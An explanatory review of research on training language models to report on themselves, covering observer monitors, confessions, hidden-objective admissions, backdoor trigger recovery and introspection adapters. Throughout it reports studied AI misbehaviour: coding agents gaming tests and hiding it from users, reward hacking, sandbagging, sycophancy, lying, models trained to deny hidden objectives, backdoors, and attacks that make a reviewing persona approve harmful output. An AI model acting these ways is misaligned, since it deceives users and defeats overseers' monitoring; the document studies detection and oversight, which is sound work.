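*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes changing the target model so that chosen information is easy to read from its activations. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small model, newly trained probes could detect up to 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control. The first attempt with 512 words failed because the component that did the scoring learned to answer "absent" every time. The training loss still fell, and only a separately trained probe exposed the failure. It makes sense to take the same precaution with trained explanations, by checking them with a test that was not used to produce them.

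### Why train the model itself?

Li calls the broader programme introspective interpretability. Its goal is a model whose explanations match its behaviour or internal mechanisms and change when those change. Ideally, changing an explanation would also change the behaviour. The explanations should also be more accurate than those another model could give with the same resources and access to the same inputs and outputs.

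Li argues that introspective methods outperform outside methods of the same scale, but this follows from the third part of the definition, which excludes any model that does no better than an outsider. The substantive question is how many useful tasks have an own-model advantage. Li expects many, because a model has direct access to its computations and may be able to reuse its existing mechanisms to describe them, while an outsider must first learn to translate them. The feature experiments support the point about translation, but the strong results from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct suggest that a closely related model can share the benefit.

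Researchers have not yet tested whether descriptions of internal features update when the model changes, because Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed. Guo and colleagues did find explanations that changed along with a model's behaviour. Li also reports an objection from Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, that further training might break the mechanism that produces the explanations instead of updating the explanations.

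Even without special access to its own computations, a trained explainer could make interpretability cheaper by reducing the number of labels a developer has to pay for. With 1,024 labelled features per layer (about 32,000 in total, or 0.8% of the full training set of four million), Llama reached 71% of its final score for similarity to the labels. Qwen reached only 35% of its own, lower final score. Llama's score with this smaller set was nearly as good as the score from looking up the closest match in the full set of labelled features.

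Another possible gain is broader coverage, since the explainer can describe vectors that belong to no dictionary and an autoencoder's descriptions can include possibilities that nobody thought to ask about. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known flaws in the models that score answers during training. With an autoencoder, the agent could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held knowledge of those flaws. This prior knowledge may be a practical benefit of using a model to read itself, but it makes it harder to tell whether a description came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own memory. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a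 later layer never mentioned the underlying cause.

Li also hopes to help people who don't use interpretability tools. In one conversation, someone could ask the model what influenced a diagnosis and then tell it to ignore the patient's gender. For that to work, the training has to cover questions whose answers aren't obvious. Li points out that a model needs no introspection to report that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". The existing tools are also still needed to supply training examples and check the results.

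A developer could have a trained explainer describe millions of features, then use patching to test only those with worrying descriptions. False alarms would be fairly easy to dismiss. But if the explainer described a dangerous feature as harmless, the developer would not test it.

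## Can a trained self-predictor catch misbehaviour that other monitors miss?

On one open model, a trained self-predictor was better on average at recognising misbehaviour than a much larger outside model reading the same conversations (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, by Alex Lin Wang, Linus Yifeng Tang, Dami Choi and Neil Chowdhury). The paper appeared on 18 November 2026, so other groups have had little time to replicate the result. The self-predictor's advantage over the outside model was large when a user's opinion had swayed the answer, an influence that leaves little trace in the text. Its advantage over a version of the same model trained to be honest was much smaller.

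### A separate role for answering questions

Wang and colleagues added their observer to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. When someone asks about the assistant in a special query turn, the model answers as the observer, in the third person. Both roles use the same weights, but the question-and-answer training grades only what the observer writes. The researchers can therefore reward the observer only for accuracy, while the assistant also has to be helpful and follow instructions.

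The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on about 45,000 examples. Half were about responses the assistant had not yet written. For each prompt, they sampled five responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions whose answers were supposed to fit at least four of them. In one example, the prompt is a word problem about two people rowing boats, and the observer has to predict the opening phrase of the response. The target answer is a sentence introducing a step-by-step calculation.

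The other half were about finished responses, which the assistant had written under instructions to show one of 500 traits. In one case, the assistant had to sound like a disappointed museum educator, and a user demanded a reply entirely in lower case. The assistant complied but lamented the request as a sign of cultural decline. The observer, which could not see the trait instruction, had to say whether the assistant had done what the user asked. Haiku wrote the target answer with access to the trait. Haiku's questions never named the trait, and covered things a reviewer might ask about, such as truthfulness, manipulation and privacy.

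The answers about finished responses are Haiku's judgements, so they are less reliable than labels made by counting what a model does. Haiku wrote five answers at a time, and some describe the wrong response. In 15.2% of the answers, a quotation of at least 25 characters appears only in one of the other four responses. The researchers did not remove these examples. Answers about finished responses were also longer than the predictions, and made up 79% of the text the observer learned to write. Training on them alone still gave a better monitor (mean AUROC 0.890) than training on predictions alone (0.878). The even mix of the two did best.

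### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. Some questions were multiple choice, with one option describing Qwen's response to a prompt and the others describing four other models' responses. General knowledge about AI assistants is little help on these questions, because every option describes something an assistant did.

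The rest were 4,520 counterfactual questions from CHIVE, the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built to find unexpected behaviour. The observer had to predict how often a behaviour would occur after an edit to the prompt. Its reward was one minus the squared error of its forecast (the Brier score), as in the training by Zeng and colleagues.

In one training question, a user asked for a reply in the appropriate language to "has,lo,que,quieras", which is Spanish for "do whatever you want". The prompt also reminded the assistant that it could search the internet. In 3 of 10 responses, the assistant treated the phrase as a greeting. After the researchers deleted the reminder, it did so in 2 of 10. They convert a count of k in n responses into a target y with a small correction:

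y = (k + ½) / (n + 1) = 2.5 / 11 ≈ 0.23

The correction keeps the target away from 0 and 1, because ten responses can't establish that a behaviour never happens. With a target of 0.23, a forecast of 30% scores 1 − (0.30 − 0.23)², or about 0.995, while a forecast of 90% scores about 0.55.

This reward gives the observer no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Suppose a behaviour has probability q of occurring, and the observer states p. The expected Brier score for a single response is:

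q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the expected error is lowest when p equals q.

### Keeping the assistant steady

For most of the training, the researchers used on-policy distillation to keep the assistant's behaviour from changing. The model writes responses to ordinary prompts in its assistant role, and training moves its probability for each token towards the original model's. Because the model being trained writes the responses, the correction applies to whatever it has started to do differently.

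This preserved the assistant's abilities better than its behaviour. Without reasoning, its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam fell from 66.8% to 64.1%, while its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 77.3% to 82.8%. With reasoning, most scores barely changed. But when the researchers sampled the trained assistant again on 120 training prompts, only 70% of the prediction labels still matched its responses. The median length of its responses to prediction prompts also fell from 178 words to 140.

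Only 34% of the labels about finished responses still fitted. That figure probably overstates the drift, because each label describes one particular response, and a new response from the original assistant would often fail to match it too.

### Five kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that they had kept out of its training:

- **Sycophancy (1,500 cases).** The assistant judges whether the author of a forum post is in the wrong, after the user has given an opinion. The monitor has to say whether the verdict would change without that opinion. In a case about not tipping for takeaway food, the assistant supported the author in 14 of 15 neutral runs but condemned the author in 4 of 5 runs after the user did.
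- **Lies under harmful framing (146 cases).** A user says they are building a weapon, then asks a multiple-choice science question. The assistant counts as lying if it consistently gives a different answer from its usual one, whether or not its usual answer is correct.
- **Reward hacking (40 cases).** The assistant works on coding tasks with tests that no valid solution can pass, and it has instructions to flag faulty tests. The monitor reads one step and decides whether to allow it, allow it with a note, pause for a human or block it.
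- **WeirdChat.** The assistant claims to be human, or claims to have run code that it never ran, and the monitor has to say whether it lied.
- **Value leakage (nine estimation questions).** The monitor sees an estimate, such as the number of spots on all giraffes, and predicts whether adding a bet or a similar note would push later estimates up, down or neither. In the reverse version, it sees the prompt with the note and predicts the effect of removing it.

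For the main comparison, the researchers made each monitor answer immediately and used its token probabilities as the score.

| Monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained on the same questions, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation decoder | 0.796 |
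| Original Qwen reading the transcript as a monitor | 0.793 |
| Original assistant asked follow-up questions | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small trained as an observer of Qwen | 0.684 |
| Nemotron-3-Super trained as an observer of Qwen | 0.647 |

The activation decoder is a serious competitor because it follows a recipe that Transluce published in August (Choi et al.). The honesty-trained assistant learned from examples of honest answers. Its score is the best of nine training runs, and a prompt asking it to answer through an explicitly honest channel raises that score to 0.884. Wang and colleagues left the prompted version out of their main comparison because they had not tuned prompts for the other methods.

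The next table breaks down the scores of the observer, the honesty-trained assistant with that prompt, and the best Inkling-Small run that has detailed results. Inkling-Small's mean in the table is 0.663, lower than the 0.684 in the paper's main text.

| Test | Observer | Honesty training and prompt | Inkling-Small as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.615 |
| Lies under harmful framing | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
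| Reward hacking | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.550 |
| WeirdChat | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.627 |
| Value leakage | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.673 |
| Mean | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.663 |

The observer's advantage over the prompted honest assistant comes entirely from the value leakage test. On the other four tests, the honest assistant averages 0.913 and the observer 0.912. The value leakage test most resembles forecasting, which may favour a model trained to predict behaviour, and it draws on only nine underlying questions. On this evidence, observer training is at least as good as honesty training, but a developer who already has an honesty-trained model might gain little from adding an observer.

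### Where the text is enough

An outside reader can catch some misbehaviour without help from the model. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on WeirdChat, slightly above the observer, because a chatbot that claims to live in Singapore is plainly lying. On sycophancy, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.697, while the observer scored 0.863. The observer is most valuable here because a one-word verdict on a forum post looks the same whether or not the user's opinion caused it.

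The reward-hacking result is harder to interpret because the test is small. Its 20 bad cases and 20 good ones give only 400 pairs to rank. The observer's 0.985 corresponds to 394 correct pairs and the honest assistant's 0.965 to 386. Moving one bad case from the top of a ranking to the bottom would make 20 correct pairs incorrect, which is more than the eight-pair difference between the two.

Much larger tests suggest that outside models can already detect a good deal of reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5,021 items from existing datasets without training them for the task. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the rest. An observer might be useful for those transcripts, but Wang and colleagues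 tested theirs on single steps with the intermediate history removed. The steps also included the assistant's stated reasoning, which can reveal the reward hacking. In one example, the assistant had said earlier that it needed to create a missing file because it couldn't modify the tests.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at separating reward hacking from honest failure. A stronger outside monitor than GLM-5.3 might therefore reduce the observer's lead, though probably less on sycophancy, where the text contains little evidence.

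### How much comes from being the same model?

The lead of Qwen's own observer over the two outside observers trained on the same data is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks. Inkling-Small, one of the outside observers, was furthest behind on reward hacking and WeirdChat, where most of the evidence is in the text. It scored 0.627 on WeirdChat, which a lack of private information can't explain, because GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 with no special training. On lies under harmful framing, Inkling-Small beat Qwen's own observer.

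The gaps on sycophancy (0.25) and value leakage (0.22) are better evidence of an own-model advantage, because an outside model has fewer cues to read. But whatever lowered Inkling-Small's scores on WeirdChat may have lowered them here too. The tests also don't meet Singh and colleagues' condition that cues in the input must not be enough to solve the task.

In a separate test, monitors had to predict responses from the prompt alone. For a request for a dad joke, for instance, they had to choose whether the reply would open with a greeting, a question to the user, the joke itself or a preamble. Over 489 questions, the activation decoder was right 71% of the time, the observer 63%, the untrained assistant 58%, GLM-5.3 48% and an outside observer 43%. The decoder had an advantage because a fifth of its training was spent predicting responses of this kind. Still, an overseer with access to activations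 could get better forecasts from the decoder than from the observer, even though forecasting was half of the observer's initial training.

### Why reasoning lowered the score

The observer scored 0.907 when it answered immediately. When it had to reason and then state a probability, it initially did about as badly as the untrained assistant did when answering follow-up questions. Reinforcement learning raised its score in this format to 0.823 and lengthened its average reasoning from 600 tokens to 1,700. The improved score only matched that of GLM-5.3, which scored 0.822 in the same format. The observer was better than GLM-5.3 on sycophancy and worse on lies under harmful framing, where GLM-5.3 used over 6,000 tokens per judgement.

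Wang and colleagues think the answer format is the main reason for the drop. An observer whose token probabilities are 0.23 for a bad case and 0.19 for a good one ranks the pair correctly. If it has to write down a number, it may put 20% for both, and a tie gets only half credit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) similarly notes that bare yes-or-no verdicts create many ties and discard most of the ranking information in the token probabilities.

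Other results suggest that the format can't be the full explanation. GLM-5.3's score barely fell when it switched to the same format (0.828 to 0.822), though better reasoning may have made up for coarser answers. The detectors that Quan and colleagues tested also wrote reasons and a number from 0 to 100, and the best still scored 0.962. In another comparison, removing the reasoning raised one small Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger one's from 0.977 to 0.950. The observer may not yet have learned to reason well about the assistant, since its reinforcement learning lasted only 193 steps.

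The lower score is a practical problem for an overseer because a probability without reasons can be used to rank conversations for review, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check.

### An assistant that is easier to monitor

Training the observer also made other monitors work better on the assistant. When the researchers rebuilt all five tests from the trained assistant's responses, asking the assistant follow-up questions gave a mean AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. The activation decoder rose from 0.796 to 0.849, and GLM-5.3 from 0.828 to 0.848. The observer fell slightly to 0.899, perhaps because it had learned mostly from the original assistant's responses. The small size of this drop fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour.

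The gains were uneven. Most monitors improved on sycophancy, lies under harmful framing and value leakage, but got worse on reward hacking and WeirdChat.

Wang and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The assistant's behaviour may have become easier to read from the text. The observer's skill at reporting on itself may have spread to the assistant, which would help with follow-up questions. Or training may have reorganised the assistant's activations, making them easier for a decoder to interpret.

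GLM-5.3 sees only the text, so its modest average gain is evidence against the text being the main cause. A comparison with honesty training suggests that the activations are. On sycophancy, GLM-5.3's score rose by a similar amount after either kind of training, from 0.697 to 0.785 with honesty training and 0.799 with observer training. The decoder's score stayed at 0.64 after honesty training but rose to 0.83 after observer training.

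The rebuilt tests may also have become easier. Of 1,721 cases in which the original assistant was sycophantic, the trained assistant was clearly still sycophantic in 43.8% and clearly not in 7.8%. In the rest, its behaviour was too mixed or unstable to label, so they could not be clear examples in the new test. If those were the subtler cases, every monitor's score would rise even if no monitor had improved. Running the monitors on the same prompts before and after training, and counting only cases with a clear label both times, would help to separate this effect from a real gain.

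Training the assistant directly, with the answers rewritten in the first person, also made it easier for other monitors to judge, with GLM-5.3 reaching 0.873 and the decoder 0.828. But this training made invented claims about running code much harder for the decoder to detect, and its AUROC on them fell from 0.858 to 0.684. Training a separate observer did not cause this drop. The researchers don't know why, but they count the drop as a reason to keep the assistant and observer separate.

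### Harder conditions

All these results come from one 27-billion-parameter model, and its reasoning was switched off in nearly all the conversations the monitors judged. Wang and colleagues did not compare their observer with a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning, which might have caught some of the same cases without any training.

Developers may also be able to make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The training uses no labels and no monitor. It improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been affected in this way. An observer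 would be most useful where such reasoning still leaves out what led to the answer, so researchers need to test the two methods on the same conversations.

The researchers also told the observer what to look for. The question in the sycophancy test raises the possibility that the user's opinion mattered, and the question in the giraffe test describes the bet. The observer can answer open questions, but the researchers scored only its choices between fixed answers. They therefore did not measure whether it can name a cause that nobody suspected, a skill that Karvonen and colleagues found hard to train.

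The sycophancy and lying tests also left out ambiguous behaviour. For example, the assistant counted as sycophantic only if it adopted the user's view in at least four of five runs, and as independent only if it resisted in at least four. Real conversations will include many cases in between.

The researchers also did not test models that had acquired a hidden objective through further training. Such training would change the weights that the observer shares with the assistant, and might make the observer less truthful too. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible because training the observer had changed the assistant. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

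## Can models be trained to admit faults and hidden objectives?

Training can make a model admit to things it would otherwise deny, including objectives it was told to keep secret. This training works best when the model could already state the fact but was withholding it. If the model can't state the fact, it often confidently admits to something else after training.

A model may fail to report a fault because it doesn't know about it or because it won't say. "Knowing" here means only that the model uses the fact in its reasoning or would state it under some conditions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents had cheated, and compared each agent's reasoning with what it told the user. Very few of the failures to disclose were due to ignorance. In 454 episodes (97%), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification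 conflicted, and in 159 (34%) it recognised the conflict but did not disclose it.

The model can read the evidence of such cheating in the conversation. A tendency acquired in training may leave no evidence there, so it is more plausible that the model is unaware of it.

### Tendencies learned from examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour can sometimes describe that behaviour, even though the training never described it. One model that had learned to make risky choices described its own predisposition as "risk-seeking", as Lindsey recounts. Another that had learned to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness, and it appeared without any training in self-reporting.

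Lindsey thinks models' ability to describe a learned tendency comes at least partly from introspection, because they can still describe it when researchers force them to learn it through a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations. But as with the decision weights that Plunkett and colleagues planted, the vector could change both the model's choices and its description of itself without any introspection.

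Models have more difficulty reporting backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. The models that Betley and colleagues studied could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor but couldn't name its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the reversal curse, the tendency of models that learn a relation in one direction to fail at it in the other. A model may learn to comply with harmful requests when it sees the word "SUDO" without learning to answer "SUDO" when asked what makes it comply, and making it more honest would not help it give an answer it hasn't learned.

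One remedy is to add reversed examples to the training data, with the response before the prompt. This had worked on large models such as GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They allowed 200 guesses at the trigger and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. The average scores rose from 0 to only 0.02 and 0.042.

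The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to propose triggers. They added each trigger to ten harmful requests and ran the poisoned model on them. The reward was higher if the trigger made the model comply and if it was short. After some training, the models abruptly began to name the right trigger. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter that used the recovered triggers detected inputs containing them with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

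This method addresses a model's ignorance of its own behaviour, and the correct answers used in training come from measuring that behaviour. But a model could earn the reward by trial and error, without using anything it knows about itself. The auditor also has to know what kind of misconduct the trigger causes.

### A confession with its own reward

OpenAI's confessions method trains a model to report faults in the response it has just given. Manas Joglekar and colleagues published it in December 2025, after training GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report when asked. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the report covers the instructions and objectives that the response should have satisfied, how well the response satisfied each one, and anything ambiguous about them. Another model scored the report for completeness and accuracy. The researchers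 used this procedure in 25% of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

The score for the confession has no effect on the reward for the main task. If a model earned 1 point by cheating on a task and lost it by admitting that it cheated, training would discourage confession. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point whatever it says and earns more if its confession is accurate. As with the observer's reports, using confessions to train away bad behaviour could favour models that hide it, the ML Safety Newsletter warns.

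Rewarding the confession separately from the response removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. The method relies on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the judge. If the judge can't detect a fault from the response, a confession that leaves it out may score as well as one that admits it.

Joglekar and colleagues ran 12 evaluations. In 11 of them, the trained model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. The DeepLearning.AI article gives more detail for the five evaluations of hallucination, meaning invented facts:

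| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1) and falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated (11.0 out of 53.2). These rates are approximate because the percentages for the four outcomes add up to only 95.3%.

If the model had learned only that confessions were expected, the two rates would be about equal. The gap shows that its confessions carry information, though some of that information could come from recognising questions about obscure facts, which another model could also do.

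The evaluations provide less evidence about concealment. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, every observed failure to confess came from confusion rather than an attempt to hide something. Training may have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model had become more willing to admit wrongdoing.

A small reproduction by the blogger abhishuoza supports this explanation. Qwen3-8B had to write five sentences of specified lengths and state each sentence's word count. It usually stated the requested number whether or not the sentence matched it. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the confession request included an instruction to number every word first, and larger models were more likely to count without that instruction. Training made confessions more honest, even when the system prompt said that failed answers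 would count against the model. But when the prompt included an order to claim full compliance, the model confessed honestly for only about 3% of non-compliant answers.

In that experiment, at least 90% of the answers broke the length rules at every stage of training, so a model that always confessed to some failure would nearly always have been right. But the model had to grade each sentence separately in its confession, which makes a blanket admission less successful.

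### From wrong answers to secret objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested concealment more directly by putting the secret in the system prompt, so the model was certain to know it. They gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while indefinitely sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers then asked the model about its objectives.

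Self-report fine-tuning used 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. The assistant answered correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The training covered both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score:

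F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to. Across the four tasks, the model scored 0 before training, because it always denied having a secret, and 0.98 afterwards. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to having one in 0–1% of cases. When questioned further, the model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

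The low rate of false admissions shows that the model had not simply learned to say "yes". But the comparison runs contained no confidential instructions, so a model that admitted to a hidden objective whenever its prompt demanded secrecy would have done equally well on detection. A better comparison would include prompts with harmless secrets.

Changes to the training data provide stronger evidence that the model learned more than how to word an admission. Li, Phuong and Tan put the false answers into the conversation without training the model to produce them, and trained it only on the second turn. The model no longer revealed any details on any task, even though the wording of the admissions was the same.

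Another version used difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, mostly failed to make it admit hidden objectives. It worked substantially better to train the model to call the wrong answer true. The habit of reporting its own beliefs seems to be what carried over.

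The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. The original model did so 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Li, Phuong and Tan trace this drop to the training on false answers, and think the drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause. A developer could avoid the side effect by leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a trained copy about the transcript. In their tests, this copy detected hidden objectives nearly as well but recovered fewer details. It also lost its resistance to decoys, which are innocent cover stories that the prompt supplies in case the model starts to confess.

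Because the objective was in the prompt, the study addresses models that hide an objective but not models that are unaware of one. Li, Phuong and Tan caution that a model might learn an objective from training without being able to state it.

### A reviewer that can be switched on

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, studied an open reproduction of a model that Anthropic had built for practising audits. The reproduction's developers trained Llama-3.3-70B to exploit invented flaws in the systems that score its answers, and then to deny doing so. One of these flaws was a supposed preference for responses that give the population of every country they mention.

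The method adds an "honest persona" to the model as a LoRA adapter. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't change the answer. An auditor then switches it on. The persona reviews the answer and ends with a pass or fail verdict.

To create training data, the researchers gave a model the same task under two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 both prompts and both responses and had it write the target reviews. Including the prompts and both responses was meant to stop the persona from just imitating an outside reviewer. If a reader could write the target review from the response alone, the model could learn to do the same without using any knowledge of its own conduct.

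| Reviewer of the test model's responses | Flawed responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on the original Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained on the test model's responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The false-positive rate was therefore under 5%. The training data for the persona in the last row also left out reward hacking and related topics, so its skill carried over from training on other faults. Each figure is for the best of two to four versions of the instruction that starts the review.

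A persona that had learned only to look for suspicious features could also score well. The original Llama caught 46.1% of the flawed responses with no knowledge of the invented flaws, so many of the responses must have looked odd. Training might have made the persona better at noticing such oddities. Training the same persona into the original Llama and having it review the test model's responses would check this, but the baselines did not include it.

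The written reviews are harder to attribute to guesswork. In some, the persona wrote that the reward model favoured mentions of country populations, and in many it named a fictional Oxford study from the test model's training. The persona's own training data contained none of the invented flaws, so this knowledge must have come from the test model. The persona sometimes listed the flaws even when the auditor switched it on in an empty conversation. Dietz and colleagues did not measure how often the reviews contained such details, so we can't tell how much of the 96.6% reflects knowledge and how much reflects guesswork.

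The persona performed very badly at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the persona fails because it lacks the information needed to report the fabrication. Attackers can also target the persona. An automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to make it approve a harmful response, although adding one line to the instruction protected the Qwen model for at least 50 attempts.

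### One adapter for many models

An auditor often has no suspicious response to show a model and wants to ask what it learned from fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool for this. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter A to make every copy describe its own behaviour:

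L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that planted behaviour i, x is a general question about unusual behaviour, and y is the correct description. A second round of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

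The adapter also helped with the test model that Dietz and colleagues used. When asked 100 general questions, that model admitted to 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

False reports are a serious problem. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described such behaviour in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other hidden behaviours falsely described it in 15.8% of theirs. If one in ten audited models were deliberately underperforming, one such response would raise the probability that a model was doing so from 10% to only about 19%.

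Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often attributed behaviours from its training to the models it was tested on, especially the original Llama. An adapter that had learned only what sort of thing to admit would do this with any model. Adding models with harmless behaviours to the training examples lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviours.

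Models can make convincing false admissions even without an adapter. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four AuditBench traits, including self-promotion, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, such as maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on how the question was worded. A vivid confession is therefore weak evidence unless it includes something the model could not have drawn from the question or from general ideas about bad AI.

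In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) independently tested introspection adapters on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0.00 for one that switched to French entirely. For the second model, at least 99% of answers described a behaviour it did not have. Across all eight models, the figure was 59%.

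The adapter scored 1.00 on only two behaviours, and the default settings in the published code would have put both in its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm that the released adapter used those settings. If it did, the perfect scores show that the adapter can recognise behaviours it was trained on, an ability that is much less useful for finding unexpected ones. The method may also work better on larger models than this test suggests, since Shenoy and colleagues found that adapters improved with model size.

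Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter confined to one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and it seems too small to teach the model hundreds of facts about itself. If they are right, the remaining failures happen when the adapter doesn't bring out information that is already in the network.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to improve access by training a new adapter for each model. They found a direction for the behaviour by subtracting the model's average activations on neutral examples from its average on the fine-tuning data, much as Lindsey made concept vectors. Training kept this direction active while the model answered general questions about itself, and a further penalty stopped the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with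 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and the share of answers with invented behaviours fell to 29%.

The method needs the fine-tuning data, so the reports might only summarise that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method at five points during the training of the model that switched to French, using the same data each time. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report at the two points before the model had properly learned the behaviour, compared with more than half at the three later points. An adapter that only summarised the data would have reported the switch to French from the start.

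## Do the reported safety gains reduce risk?

Training a model to report on itself more accurately reduces risk only if the reports stay accurate for kinds of behaviour that were absent from the training, and when the model has a reason to conceal what it did. Someone must also act on the reports in time to prevent harm, and the training itself must not cause harm. None of the studies described so far measured whether harmful incidents became rarer, so the evidence for each condition has to come from separate experiments.

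### What goes into a better score

Some of the improvement on a benchmark may have little to do with self-knowledge. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues gives no credit for an answer that the scoring software can't read. The raw score s is therefore the share of answers that are readable, p, times the average score on those answers, q:

s = p · q

If training raises p from 0.8 to 1.0 and q from 0.5 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The part of this gain that comes from better answers is the change in q times the average of the two values of p, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 45% of the gain. The other 55% comes from readability.

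Zeng and colleagues did this calculation for their three main models. Better answers accounted for 88% of the gain for Qwen3-8B, 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-8B had the smallest gain. For the other two models, most of the improvement came from following the answer format, which doesn't make a model's account of itself more accurate.

### Behaviour outside the tests

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer. Their models learned to make yes-or-no predictions about ordinary conversations and then did better on planted hints and alignment audits. Transfer in the other direction, from planted causes to natural ones, looks less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

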